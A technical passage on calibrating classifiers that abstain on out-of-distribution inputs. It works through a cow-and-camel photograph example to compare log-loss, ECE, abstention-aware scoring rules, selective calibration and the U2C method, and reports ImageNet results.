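| 0.095 if accepted, 0.75 if rejected | 0.354 | 0.102 |

Weijs and colleagues split the average logarithmic score in a way that explains the middle row:

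$$\text{score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty, here 0.500, is the loss from knowing only the overall share of outsiders. Resolution, here 0.146, is the reduction in that loss from sorting the photographs into groups with different shares. The reliability term, where zero is best, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecasts from the frequencies in each group. Both versions of the rule sort the photographs identically, so they have the same resolution. The reliability term is zero for the observed rates and infinite for the hard output. The epistemic score therefore supplies useful information about outsiders, but the false certainty of the hard output outweighs it.

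The figure of 0.354 is somewhat optimistic because the rates are scored on the same photographs they come from, which Weijs and colleagues call unacceptable for independent evaluation. The effect is small with two rates and 1,000 photographs. A much bigger problem is that the rates depend on the share of outsiders, which engineers rarely know.

If the system moves to a valley where only 2% of photographs are OOD, and the rule still rejects 60% of those and 5% of the rest, the correct probability of "none" is 0.20 after a rejection and 0.009 after an acceptance. With these probabilities, the accept-or-reject part is 0.076 nats. With the old ones it is 0.183, which is worse than the 0.098 the engineer would get by ignoring the epistemic score and always giving "none" a probability of 0.02.

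If the rule rejects 16% of all photographs in use, and false rejections make up at most 5% of all photographs, she can infer that at least 69% of the rejected ones are OOD. But she can't tell from the rejection rate how many of the accepted ones are OOD. The rate would be the same whether 12% of all photographs were OOD and the rule rejected nearly all of them, or 50% were OOD and it rejected only 27% of them. In the second case, 43% of the accepted photographs would be OOD. To tell these cases apart, she needs labels for some accepted photographs, or a method such as POSCOD that estimates the OOD share from unlabelled inputs.

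### Is the rule a forecast at all?

The engineer could reply that the rule was never meant to give probabilities. On this view, (0, 0, 1) is an instruction to send the photograph to the warden, and the 1 is only a code. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) describes a formulation of abstention that works this way. It adds an extra category to the labels, but no input has that category as its true label, and choosing it incurs the same loss for every input. The cost-based model that Franc and colleagues analyse also treats refusal as an action that incurs a loss. If the 1 is a code for an action, it makes no sense to take its logarithm as a log-likelihood.

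The NLL can also rank systems in the wrong order for someone who only needs decisions. Suppose a refusal has a loss of 0.2, any wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the network misclassifies 10% of ID photographs, whether or not the rule would accept them. The reject-or-classify rule then has a loss of 32 from refusals, 80 from accepted outsiders and 76 from misclassified animals, or 0.188 per photograph. Refusing everything gives a loss of 0.2 per photograph, and answering everything gives 0.28. The system that always gives "none" a probability of 0.2 never refuses if it picks the label with the highest probability, so its loss is also 0.28. The NLL still ranks this system above the rule, because its NLL is finite and the rule's is infinite.

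Weijs and colleagues explain when an infinite penalty makes economic sense. If a gambler reinvests all her winnings in the next horse race, her long-run growth depends on the logarithm of what she bets on each winner. If she bets nothing on the horse that wins, she loses everything and can never bet again. A reservoir operator who prepares for an inflow of 200 cubic metres per second and gets 210 wastes some water, but can start afresh next month. The warden is more like the operator, because overlooking one screwdriver doesn't stop her from handling the next photograph well.

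The objection is correct for the warden, and the worked example shows how far it extends. Suppose a false rejection has a loss of 1 and a false acceptance has a loss of $k$, ignoring mistakes between cow and camel. If the probability of "none" is $q$, rejecting is better when $kq>1-q$. For the accepted photographs $q$ is 0.095, so accepting them is right if $k$ is below 9.5. For the rejected ones $q$ is 0.75, so rejecting them is right if $k$ is above ⅓. Anyone whose $k$ is between ⅓ and 9.5 would make the same decisions with the observed rates as with the hard output, so the output's false certainty does them no harm.

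Outside these limits, the hard output is misleading. Suppose another program uses the same output to steer a vehicle through the pasture, and treating an unknown obstacle as a cow is 50 times as bad as stopping for no reason. With the observed rates, carrying on after an acceptance has an expected loss of 50 × 0.095, or about 4.8, compared with 0.9 for stopping, so the program should stop. The hard output gives an unknown obstacle a probability of zero, so the program carries on however bad that mistake would be.

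The logarithmic score in effect adds up the losses of users with every possible $k$. Each of them is indifferent between accepting and rejecting at some probability $\tau=1/(1+k)$, and we can scale the costs so that a false acceptance costs $1-\tau$ and a false rejection costs $\tau$. If the forecast for an outsider is $q$, the users with $\tau$ above $q$ wrongly accept it. With a weight $w(\tau)$ for each kind of user, their total loss is

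$$\int_q^1(1-\tau)\,w(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

With equal weights this is $(1-q)^2/2$, half the Brier score. With the weights $1/(\tau(1-\tau))$ it is $-\log q$. These weights grow without limit as $\tau$ approaches 0 or 1, so at $q=0$ the total is infinite because of the users for whom a false acceptance is enormously worse than a false rejection. The Brier score suits a mixed group of users better if few of them consider one error so much worse than the other.

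When the rule outputs a probability of zero, a later system also can't correct it with other evidence. Suppose a second camera photographs the tractor and its picture is 1,000 times as likely for an outsider as for a cow or camel. If the two pictures give independent evidence, updating the observed rate of 0.095 gives "none" a probability of 99%, but updating the rule's zero still gives zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and any multiple of zero is zero. Weijs and colleagues give this as a reason never to assign a probability of zero to something that could happen.

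They also observe that people seldom take forecasts of complete certainty literally. A warden who has checked a few hundred rejections and found ordinary animals in about a quarter of them will read "1" as roughly 0.75. A program won't make this correction unless someone codes it in. So whether the NLL is a fair test depends on who or what uses the output. An engineer can avoid the problem by passing on only the words "cow", "camel" and "refused", without probabilities.

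### Scores designed for abstention

Several scores give an abstaining system credit without treating abstention as a claim of certainty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a correct answer $1-\tau$ points, a wrong answer $-\tau$ and an abstention 0. The best policy is again Chow's rule, which here means answering only if the probability of being right is above $\tau$. On the 1,000 photographs with $\tau=0.8$, the rule gains 0.2 points for each of 684 correct answers and loses 0.8 for each of 156 wrong ones, an average of 0.012 points per photograph. This is slightly better than refusing everything, which scores 0. The comparison is the same as the one with a penalty of 0.2 per refusal.

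This kind of score checks decisions at only one threshold. A system may also fail to follow the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that most of the language-model tests it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and proposed stating a confidence target in the instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tried this on 12 versions of small open models. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models reacted to the instruction's wording, so their abstentions were poor evidence of how likely they were to be right.

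A score can also cover all thresholds and stay finite. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a family with the weights $w(\tau)=\tau^{\alpha-1}(1-\tau)^{\beta-1}$. The logarithmic score is the case $\alpha=\beta=0$, and the penalties are bounded whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, a forecast of zero for something that happens gets twice the penalty of a forecast of one for something that doesn't. If the event is "this input is an outsider", the score therefore penalizes a false acceptance twice as much as a false rejection. According to *Probabilistic supervised learning*, however, a strictly proper loss that avoids extreme penalties can't depend only on the probability given to what actually happened.

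Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, keep the logarithm but change what the extra output means. Their network divides one unit of money among $m$ known classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays $o$ times the stake, and the reserve comes back unchanged, so the score is

$$\log(o\,b_y+b_{m+1}),$$

where $b_y$ is the bet on the true class and $b_{m+1}$ the reserve. Holding back everything scores $\log 1=0$ whatever the label turns out to be, so a false rejection no longer costs infinity.

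Suppose $o=1.5$ and the network gives the sharp cow a probability of 0.82. It should then bet 0.46 on "cow" and hold back 0.54. For the blurred cow, where its higher probability is 0.55, it should hold back everything. In general, it should bet only if some class has a probability above $1/o$, here two thirds, which is Chow's rule in a different form. The bets are not probabilities, and the output is the same whenever the highest probability is below two thirds.

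The loss covers only the known classes, but one can extend it to inputs from outside them by making it depend only on the share the model reserves for abstaining. The reject-or-classify rule reserves nothing on the inputs it accepts, so its loss on each of the 80 false acceptances would be infinite. In a small experiment with two overlapping clusters of points, Liu and colleagues found that their network rejected a distant third cluster about as readily as points on the boundary between the first two. A network that used entropy to decide what to reject rejected the third cluster only after most of the other points.

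None of these scores lets a forecaster report that she doesn't know what the probability is. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies forecasters who report a set of probabilities, such as a chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.8. Earlier work had proved that no fixed score can make the true set the single best report. The forecaster can't tell which report is best when different probabilities in her set favour different reports. Singh and colleagues get around this by having the user of the forecast announce in advance which methods might be used to turn a set into a decision, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case, and how likely each method is. They then score the forecaster using a method drawn at random. An engineer could use such a score for a rejected photograph only after replacing (0, 0, 1) with a set. The set could be every output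 that gives "none" a probability of at least 0.69, the bound that follows from a rejection rate of 16%.

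## The effect on calibration

The ECE of the reject-or-classify rule is always finite, because it averages gaps between confidence and accuracy, and no gap can exceed 1. The rule's confidence is the largest of its $c+1$ probabilities, which is 1 when it rejects an input, because "none" gets probability 1, and the network's own confidence when it accepts one. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove two lemmas that give the rule's ECE in each of four cases.

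| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ID | the network's own ECE on these inputs | 1 |
| OOD | the network's mean confidence on these inputs | 0 |

A rejected screwdriver adds nothing to the calibration error, because the rule correctly labels it "none" with confidence 1. A rejected cow gets the same label and confidence, but the label is wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 1. An accepted tractor can only be labelled "cow" or "camel", so its accuracy is zero and the gap equals its confidence, 0.92. The rule changes nothing for an accepted cow.

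The proofs weight each confidence by how often it occurs, so the lemmas fit the binned ECE better than the paper's own definition.

### Errors that cancel

In the test with 1,000 photographs, the rule accepts 760 ID and 80 OOD photographs and rejects 40 ID and 120 OOD ones. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.8 on every ID photograph and classifies 80% of them correctly, while its confidence on the OOD photographs averages 0.7. Use one bin for accepted photographs and one for rejected ones. The accepted photographs have a mean confidence of 0.790 and an accuracy of 608/840, or 0.724. The rejected ones have a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is

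$$0.84\times 0.067+0.16\times 0.25=0.096.$$

The four cases give the same figure. Each of the 40 false rejections counts as 1 and each of the 80 false acceptances as 0.7, so the total is 96 per 1,000 photographs.

Suppose the network is more accurate on ID photographs but underconfident, with 85% correct at a confidence of 0.78. Among accepted photographs, the mean confidence (0.772) then nearly matches the accuracy (0.769), and the ECE falls to 0.043. The rule still accepts the same 80 outsiders with the same confidence and rejects the same 40 animals, but the network's underconfidence about animals now offsets its overconfidence about outsiders. If the engineer measured the error in each of the four groups separately and averaged the results, it would rise from 0.096 to 0.149.

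Pooling groups in one bin can lower the ECE but never raise it, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel before the formula takes the absolute value. Finer bins would separate confidences of 0.70 and 0.78, but not an outsider and a cow with the same confidence. With the usual equal-width bins, rejected photographs also share the top bin with accepted ones that the network is almost sure about, so underconfidence on the accepted ones can offset some of the false rejections.

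Confidence can be accurate even when it relies on this cancellation. If a warden can't tell accepted outsiders from accepted animals, and 77% of the labels she sees with a confidence of 0.77 are right, then 0.77 is accurate for her. But the errors cancel only at one particular share of outsiders. With no outsiders, the cautious network would be underconfident by 0.07 on the photographs it accepts. If half of all photographs showed outsiders, it would be overconfident by 0.16.

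Opposite errors also occur together in real systems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such errors in 12 language models on four benchmarks. Their method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the signed difference between outcome and confidence over neighbouring inputs. This divides the test questions into a region where the model is overconfident and one where it is underconfident. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test questions on average. The study shows that cancellation is common in some settings, but it doesn't measure cancellation for abstaining classifiers because its models answered every question.

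*V-ECE* (2026) reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately for two-class problems, which shows the direction of an error. Errors on inputs with the same predicted probability can still cancel, because the method compares that probability with the average outcome across those inputs.

For the reject-or-classify rule, a better check is to look at the probability of "none" alone. The rule gives it a probability of 0 for 840 photographs, of which 9.5% are outsiders, and a probability of 1 for 160 photographs, of which 75% are. The calibration error of this entry is

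$$0.84\times 0.095+0.16\times 0.25=0.12,$$

which is exactly the share of photographs on which the rule errs. A forecast of 0 can only be too low and a forecast of 1 only too high, so nothing can cancel. The figure is 0.12 for the cautious network too.

The ordinary ECE uses only the largest probability, so it doesn't cover the zero for "none" on accepted photographs. Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, propose a measure that uses the whole output. It sorts each prediction's probabilities from largest to smallest and averages them by rank within a bin. It also records how often the true class came first, second, third and so on, and compares the entropy of the two lists. For the photographs accepted with the cautious network, treated as one bin, the predicted list is (0.77, 0.23, 0) and the observed one is (0.77, 0.14, 0.10).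 The first entries agree, but the entropies differ by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this measure would reveal the problem. Thompson and Desai tested it only on simulated predictions that were perfectly calibrated, where it correctly approached zero as the sample grew, and didn't test how well it detects miscalibration.

### A finite score and an infinite one

A single false rejection among 1,000 otherwise perfect predictions makes the NLL infinite but adds only 0.001 to the ECE, because the NLL depends on the logarithm of a probability and the ECE on the difference between two probabilities. Replacing every 1 for "none" with 0.999 and every 0 with 0.001 makes the NLL finite and changes the ECE by at most 0.001. The ECE is therefore a poor guide for a user who cares about the difference between "impossible" and "one in a thousand".

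It also gives little credit for useful information. The first network's hard output can be compared with two alternatives. One gives "none" a probability of 0.2 for every photograph, and the other uses the observed rates of 0.095 and 0.75.

| Probability of "none" | ECE | Logarithmic score for "none" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every input | 0.016 | 0.500 |
| 0 if accepted, 1 if rejected | 0.096 | infinite |
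| 0.095 if accepted, 0.75 if rejected | 0.007 | 0.354 |

The system in the first row ignores the epistemic score and would never label a screwdriver "none", yet its ECE is close to that of the system in the last row. Their logarithmic scores differ clearly, but of the two measures, only the ECE can distinguish between hard-output rules.

### What a rejection means

The rule gives "none" a probability of 1 whenever it rejects a photograph, but how often "none" is correct depends on the share of OOD photographs. If the rule rejects 60% of OOD photographs and 5% of ID ones, a rejection is 12 times as likely for an OOD photograph. By Bayes' rule, a rejection then multiplies the odds that a photograph is OOD by 12. If 20% of photographs are OOD, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If 2% are OOD, the odds rise from 1:49 to only 12:49, a probability of about 20%. In that case, the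 rule rejects 61 of every 1,000 photographs, and 49 of those are ID.

| Share of OOD inputs | Rejected per 1,000 | Rejections that are right | Outsiders among accepted inputs | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61 | 20% | 0.9% | 0.055 |
| 20% | 160 | 75% | 9.5% | 0.096 |
| 50% | 325 | 92% | 30% | 0.165 |

The last column again assumes a network that is calibrated on ID photographs at 0.8 and has a mean confidence of 0.7 on OOD inputs. The ECE is then $0.05+0.23\,\omega$, where $\omega$ is the share of OOD inputs. It is lowest when $\omega$ is small, even though rejections are least reliable there, because rejections are then rare and the ECE weights each error by how often it occurs. Someone who acts on rejections, for example by sending a ranger to look for intruders, needs the accuracy of the rejections themselves and would be badly misled by the low ECE.

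The rule's certainty is too high for any realistic share of outsiders. Rejections would be right 99% of the time only if 89% of all photographs showed outsiders.

### Calibrated on which inputs?

"Calibrated" can mean any of three things for a system that abstains. The system in the 1,000-photograph example has a different calibration error under each meaning.

| Meaning | Inputs covered | Error |
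|---|---|---|
| Calibrated within ID data | all cows and camels, before any rejection | 0 |
| Calibrated on accepted inputs | everything below the threshold, including outsiders | 0.067 |
| Calibrated over all $c+1$ outcomes | everything, with "none" as a possible label | 0.096 for the confidence, 0.12 for "none" |

A system can be calibrated on ID data as a whole without being calibrated on the ID inputs it accepts. Suppose the network is right on 80% of animals at a confidence of 0.8, but on 82% of those the rule accepts and 42% of those it rejects. It is then underconfident by 0.02 on the accepted animals. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes calibration on accepted inputs as the less strict condition because it covers fewer inputs, but the example shows that calibration on all ID inputs doesn't guarantee it.

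Suppose the rule labels 608 of 1,000 photographs correctly, labels 232 wrongly and abstains on the rest. The chance that a random input gets a wrong label is then 23.2%, but 27.6% of the labels the system gives are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that conformal methods of abstention limit the first of these rates, which a system can keep low by answering rarely. A user who reads an answer usually wants to know the second.

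### Abstaining where the probabilities are unreliable

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) use abstention to improve calibration on the inputs the system accepts. Their example is a program that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan. If the true risk is 30%, a system that abstains to avoid wrong yes-or-no answers may decline, because either answer is doubtful. But an accurate estimate of 30% could change the patient's treatment. They therefore want the system to abstain when its stated probability is likely to be wrong, even if its yes-or-no answer would probably be right.

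Let $f(X)$ be the stated probability that $Y=1$, and let $g(X)$ be 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for the rest. The system is selectively calibrated if

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\ g(X)=1]=\alpha$$

for every probability $\alpha$ that it gives to an accepted input. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the stated risks are correct for the 80% of scans that come from one machine and about 0.2 too low for the 20% that come from another. The calibration error over all scans is about 0.04, and accepting only scans from the first machine reduces it to zero. A threshold on confidence wouldn't help, because both machines produce the same range of stated risks.

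In practice, nobody knows in advance which feature identifies the inputs whose probabilities are unreliable, so Fisch and colleagues train a small network to choose which inputs to accept. This selector receives the classifier's confidence and several outlier scores, including the distance to the nearest training examples. The classifier stays fixed. The training loss penalises the selector for accepting inputs whose predicted probabilities are far from their labels, and another term stops it from rejecting everything. They train it on altered copies of the training data to prepare it for new conditions, then set the threshold at a percentile of its scores on unlabelled data.

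The penalty is an upper bound on the calibration error, and it also includes the randomness of individual outcomes. With squared differences, a correctly stated risk of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a correctly stated risk of 2% has an expected penalty of 0.02. The penalty therefore still favors selecting easy cases to some extent, which the method was meant to avoid.

Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption that it had not seen in training, and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital outside the training data. Compared with typical methods such as accepting the most confident predictions, it reduced the calibration error on accepted inputs by 18% to 25%, averaged over different acceptance rates. Rejecting inputs by some common outlier scores, as the reject-or-classify rule does, could worsen calibration. However,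 all the test inputs belonged to known classes, so the study doesn't show how the selector would treat inputs from unknown classes.

Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, trained networks to have low confidence on OOD images, as in outlier exposure. This can also make the networks underconfident on ID images, so a selector then rejects the inputs whose calibration has probably worsened. On CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the combination gave the best ID and OOD results of the methods compared, but only when it rejected enough inputs.

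Later work has also begun to check calibration on the rejected inputs. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) varies the abstention rate of language models from 5% to 90% and compares confidence with accuracy separately for kept and withheld answers. As the paper points out, accuracy on the kept answers, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether they are calibrated.

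### Why a temperature can't repair the extra class

Temperature scaling changes the logits of the known classes before the rule adds its entry for "none". That entry is 0 for accepted inputs and 1 for rejected ones at any temperature, so its calibration error stays at 0.12. Adding an adjustable constant for "none" wouldn't help if the engineer fitted it on correctly labelled ID photographs, because the best fit would again give "none" a probability of zero.

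A high temperature can reduce the harm from an accepted outsider, but it makes the classifier underconfident on ordinary inputs. Raising the temperature from 2 to 10 lowers confidence on the tractor from 0.92 to 0.62 and on the sharp cow from 0.82 to 0.57. With labelled outsiders, the engineer could choose a temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy among accepted photographs, but only because underconfidence on animals would cancel overconfidence on outsiders.

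A temperature fitted on familiar data often fails even when every input belongs to a known class. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, fitted the temperature on clean images and tested it on cloudy ones. At a medium level of cloud, temperature scaling changed one model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. At heavier levels, it increased the ECE but still lowered the NLL. Replacing the final layer with a form of Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

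### Confident mistakes behind a good average

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (November 2026) reported a case in which temperature scaling barely changed the ECE but made mistakes more confident. They trained two networks on about 191,000 chest X-rays from one hospital system to recognise a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on about 1,800 X-rays from another. The temperatures, fitted on 202 X-rays from the first system, were all between 0.74 and 0.82. On the new X-rays, temperature scaling changed the ECE by at most 0.006 in each of the four combinations of network and condition, but the average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four, for example from 0.721 to 0.764.

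A temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, so the average confidence of wrong predictions had to rise. The study is more useful as evidence that the ECE can fail to reflect this change. The same average is the quantity in the lemma for accepted outsiders, since every known label is wrong for them.

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) likewise measures calibration separately for confident wrong answers and hesitant correct ones. It suppresses the attention heads (components inside a language model) that it links to unwarranted confidence. This reduced the calibration error in both groups on all five datasets, though by less for the confident wrong answers. Lowering the confidence of every answer could not have done this, because it would have increased the error for the hesitant correct ones.

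A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the confidence a model stated in words with a confidence computed from its internal probabilities. The model was right on 99% of clean images, and both measures were almost always above 0.8 and close to the accuracy, so they looked equally well calibrated. But the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.49 for the stated confidence, no better than chance, and 0.92 for the internal one.

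Confident mistakes may not show up as unstable answers. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured how much the internal states of three open models moved under small perturbations. The states did not move clearly more for overconfident errors than for confident correct answers. An epistemic score based on this sensitivity could therefore accept overconfident errors.

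Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, try to correct confident mistakes after training. They start from isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed at that level, keeps the probabilities in order and treats all inputs alike. Their method first compares an image with its 20 nearest neighbours in a held-out set and uses conformal prediction to judge whether the network's label is probably right. If so, they apply ordinary isotonic regression. Otherwise, they pull the probabilities towards an even split, so that the prediction looks uncertain and a person reviews it.

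They repeated the experiment 30 times on each dataset. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into 20 larger ones. A prediction counts as confident if its entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, is below the threshold.

| Method | Entropy threshold | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 6.7% | 63.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3 | 3.2% | 52.3% |
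| Separate treatment of doubtful images | 0.4 | 2.4% | 50.5% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the new method removes almost two thirds of the confident mistakes, but it also leaves fewer confident correct answers. Isotonic regression with a threshold of 0.3 is simpler and achieves most of the improvement. It removes about half of the confident mistakes and keeps slightly more confident correct answers than the new method does.

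The new method raised the ECE from 2.0% to 6.5%, which Gharoun and colleagues accept as a deliberate trade-off. The doubtful group contained 47% of the images, and the network had classified about 62% of them correctly. Pulling the probabilities for these images towards an even split sends more of the mistakes to a person, but it also understates how often the network is right.

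## Replacing the hard threshold with a calibrated extra class

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose replacing the hard threshold with unified uncertainty calibration (U2C). U2C turns the epistemic score into one more logit, so the "none" class shares probability with the known classes instead of getting a probability of 0 or 1. It needs the same components as the reject-or-classify rule.

1. Set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of $u$ on the held-out examples, as before.
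2. Give the 5% of examples at or above $\theta$ the new label "none", although they show cows and camels.
3. Fit a function $h$ that turns $u$ into a logit, choosing the one with the lowest NLL on the relabelled examples.
4. For a new input, apply a single softmax to the $c$ class logits and the extra logit $h(u(x))$.

The probability of the extra class is then

$$P(\text{none}\mid x)=\frac{e^{h(u(x))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}e^{z_j/T}+e^{h(u(x))}}.$$

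Suppose the logits after temperature scaling are 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". On their own they give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding an extra class with a logit of 1 changes the output to (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), where the last entry is the extra class, and a logit of 3 changes it to (0.26, 0.04, 0.71). "Cow" stays about 7.4 times as probable as "camel" because the extra class scales the probability of every known class by the same factor.

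With the extra class, the values of the class logits matter, not just their differences as in the ordinary softmax. With an extra logit of 0 and a temperature of 2, class logits of 4 and 1 give "none" a probability of 0.10, but logits of −4 and −7 give it 0.86. Weak support for every known class therefore counts as evidence for "none". This is what Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz mean when they write that the two kinds of uncertainty can communicate.

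### Where the hard and soft rules disagree

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz take U2C's most probable label as its decision, so U2C rejects an input when the extra logit is at least as high as the largest class logit. U2C and the hard threshold together divide the inputs into four regions. In A both accept, in B only U2C rejects, in C only the hard threshold rejects, and in D both reject.

The table uses $h(u)=u-6$ as an example, with the threshold at 7.2 and the class logits already divided by the temperature.

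| Image | $u$ | Class logits | Extra logit | U2C output | Hard rule | U2C | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cow | 3.1 | 2.0, 0.5 | −2.9 | (0.81, 0.18, 0.01) | accept | accept | A |
| Tractor | 6.4 | 2.75, 0.25 | 0.4 | (0.85, 0.07, 0.08) | accept | accept | A |
| Blurred cow | 7.1 | 0.5, 0.7 | 1.1 | (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) | accept | reject | B |
| Cow painted blue | 9.0 | 5.0, 0.4 | 3.0 | (0.87, 0.01, 0.12) | reject | accept | C |
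| Screwdriver | 11.8 | 1.25, 0.25 | 5.8 | (0.01, 0.00, 0.99) | reject | reject | D |

With this $h$, U2C treats the three cows and the screwdriver the same way as the optimal rule for a mixture of ordinary inputs and outsiders. It still accepts the tractor, but the logarithmic penalty is 2.5 instead of infinity.

A lemma gives the difference between the two error rates. Write $a(B)$ and $a(C)$ for the network's accuracy on ID inputs in those regions. After collecting terms, the lemma reads

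$$\text{err}_{\text{out}}(\text{hard})-\text{err}_{\text{out}}(\text{U2C})=P_{\text{out}}(B)-P_{\text{out}}(C),$$

$$\text{err}_{\text{in}}(\text{hard})-\text{err}_{\text{in}}(\text{U2C})=P_{\text{in}}(C)\,a(C)-P_{\text{in}}(B)\,a(B).$$

The rules can differ only in B and C. U2C does better when it rejects an out-of-distribution input that the hard rule accepts, or when it accepts an in-distribution (ID) input that the hard rule rejects and the network labels correctly. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz say that many ID inputs in C would favour the hard rule, but their formula implies the opposite. The hard rule gets every ID input in C wrong by rejecting it, so U2C cannot do worse on those inputs.

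In the test with 1,000 photographs, suppose U2C accepts 15 of the 40 animals that the hard rule rejected, and the network labels 12 of them correctly. Suppose it also rejects 20 animals that the hard rule accepted, 11 of which had the right label. U2C then gains one correct answer on the animals. If it also rejects 14 of the 80 outsiders that the hard rule accepted, and accepts 6 of the 120 that the hard rule rejected, it gains eight more.

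Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz expect B and C to contain few ID inputs, because the fit should place at least 95% of the held-out data in A and at most 5% in D. The threshold itself fixes only the totals, which are 95% for A and B together and 5% for C and D together.

They call C the "Dunning-Kruger" region, after the finding that people with little skill tend to overrate it, because the network has little training data there but is still very confident. Accepting such inputs helps with the blue cow, but it can also be a mistake. Suppose a network with logits $(x,-x)$ is trained on inputs near $x=1$, and let $u$ be the distance to those inputs. At $x=50$ the distance is 49, and a hard threshold easily rejects the input. With a temperature of 2, the top class logit is 25. If $h(u)=0.4u$, the extra logit is 19.6, "none" gets a probability of 0.4%, and U2C accepts the input. If $h(u)=0.6u$, the extra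 logit is 29.4, and U2C rejects the input with 99% confidence.

So the soft rule can bring back the overconfidence far from the data, which a distance threshold had prevented. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that for a linear classifier with two classes, the region C stays bounded if the uncertainty grows faster than the logits. Held-out examples of cows and camels provide little information about how fast either grows at $x=50$.

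### The ImageNet experiment

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the two rules on a ResNet-50 with four epistemic scores: maximum logit, ASH, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours (kNN). They fitted the temperature, the threshold and $h$ on one half of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested on ten sets. Two are the fitting half and the held-out half. Three contain the known classes under covariate shift: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-v2), corrupted ones (ImageNet-C), and drawings and other artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). The other five contain only outsiders.

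The first number in each cell is the hard rule's error in percent. The number in brackets is the change with U2C, in percentage points.

| Test set | Maximum logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, half used for fitting | 25.1 (+0.2) | 25.6 (0.0) | 24.9 (0.0) | 26.7 (−0.2) |
| ImageNet, other half | 25.2 (+0.2) | 25.8 (0.0) | 34.1 (−0.5) | 27.4 (−0.3) |
| ImageNet-v2 | 38.7 (+0.4) | 39.0 (+0.2) | 49.8 (−0.5) | 40.3 (0.0) |
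| ImageNet-C | 67.7 (+0.5) | 69.7 (+0.2) | 77.1 (+0.2) | 72.7 (+1.0) |
| ImageNet-R | 79.8 (+0.4) | 78.7 (+0.3) | 87.4 (0.0) | 81.4 (+0.7) |
| NINCO | 77.2 (−2.2) | 67.6 (−1.4) | 30.8 (−0.4) | 73.3 (−5.1) |
| SSB-Hard | 84.8 (−1.7) | 83.2 (−1.1) | 47.2 (0.0) | 87.1 (−2.0) |
| iNaturalist | 51.8 (−3.5) | 15.9 (−0.2) | 16.5 (−2.2) | 58.5 (−7.4) |
| Texture | 52.9 (−2.9) | 16.3 (+0.3) | 28.0 (−3.1) | 10.5 (−1.2) |
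| OpenImage-O | 58.6 (−3.3) | 34.6 (−1.3) | 21.5 (−1.9) | 55.3 (−5.9) |

In the last five rows, every known label is wrong, so the error is the false acceptance rate. With the maximum logit, the hard rule accepts 51.8% of the iNaturalist photographs and 84.8% of the SSB-Hard images. U2C lowers these rates by 3.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The next table gives the ECE in the same form.

| Test set | Maximum logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | kNN |
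|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, half used for fitting | 7.0 (−0.7) | 7.1 (−0.6) | 7.7 (−0.6) | 7.2 (−0.9) |
| ImageNet, other half | 6.2 (−0.6) | 6.6 (−0.6) | 21.4 (−1.6) | 7.3 (−0.8) |
| ImageNet-v2 | 14.5 (−0.1) | 13.5 (−0.2) | 35.9 (−1.5) | 12.0 (0.0) |
| ImageNet-C | 48.0 (−0.4) | 52.2 (−0.2) | 67.4 (−0.2) | 55.0 (+1.6) |
| ImageNet-R | 56.3 (−1.0) | 53.1 (0.0) | 74.9 (0.0) | 54.5 (+2.9) |
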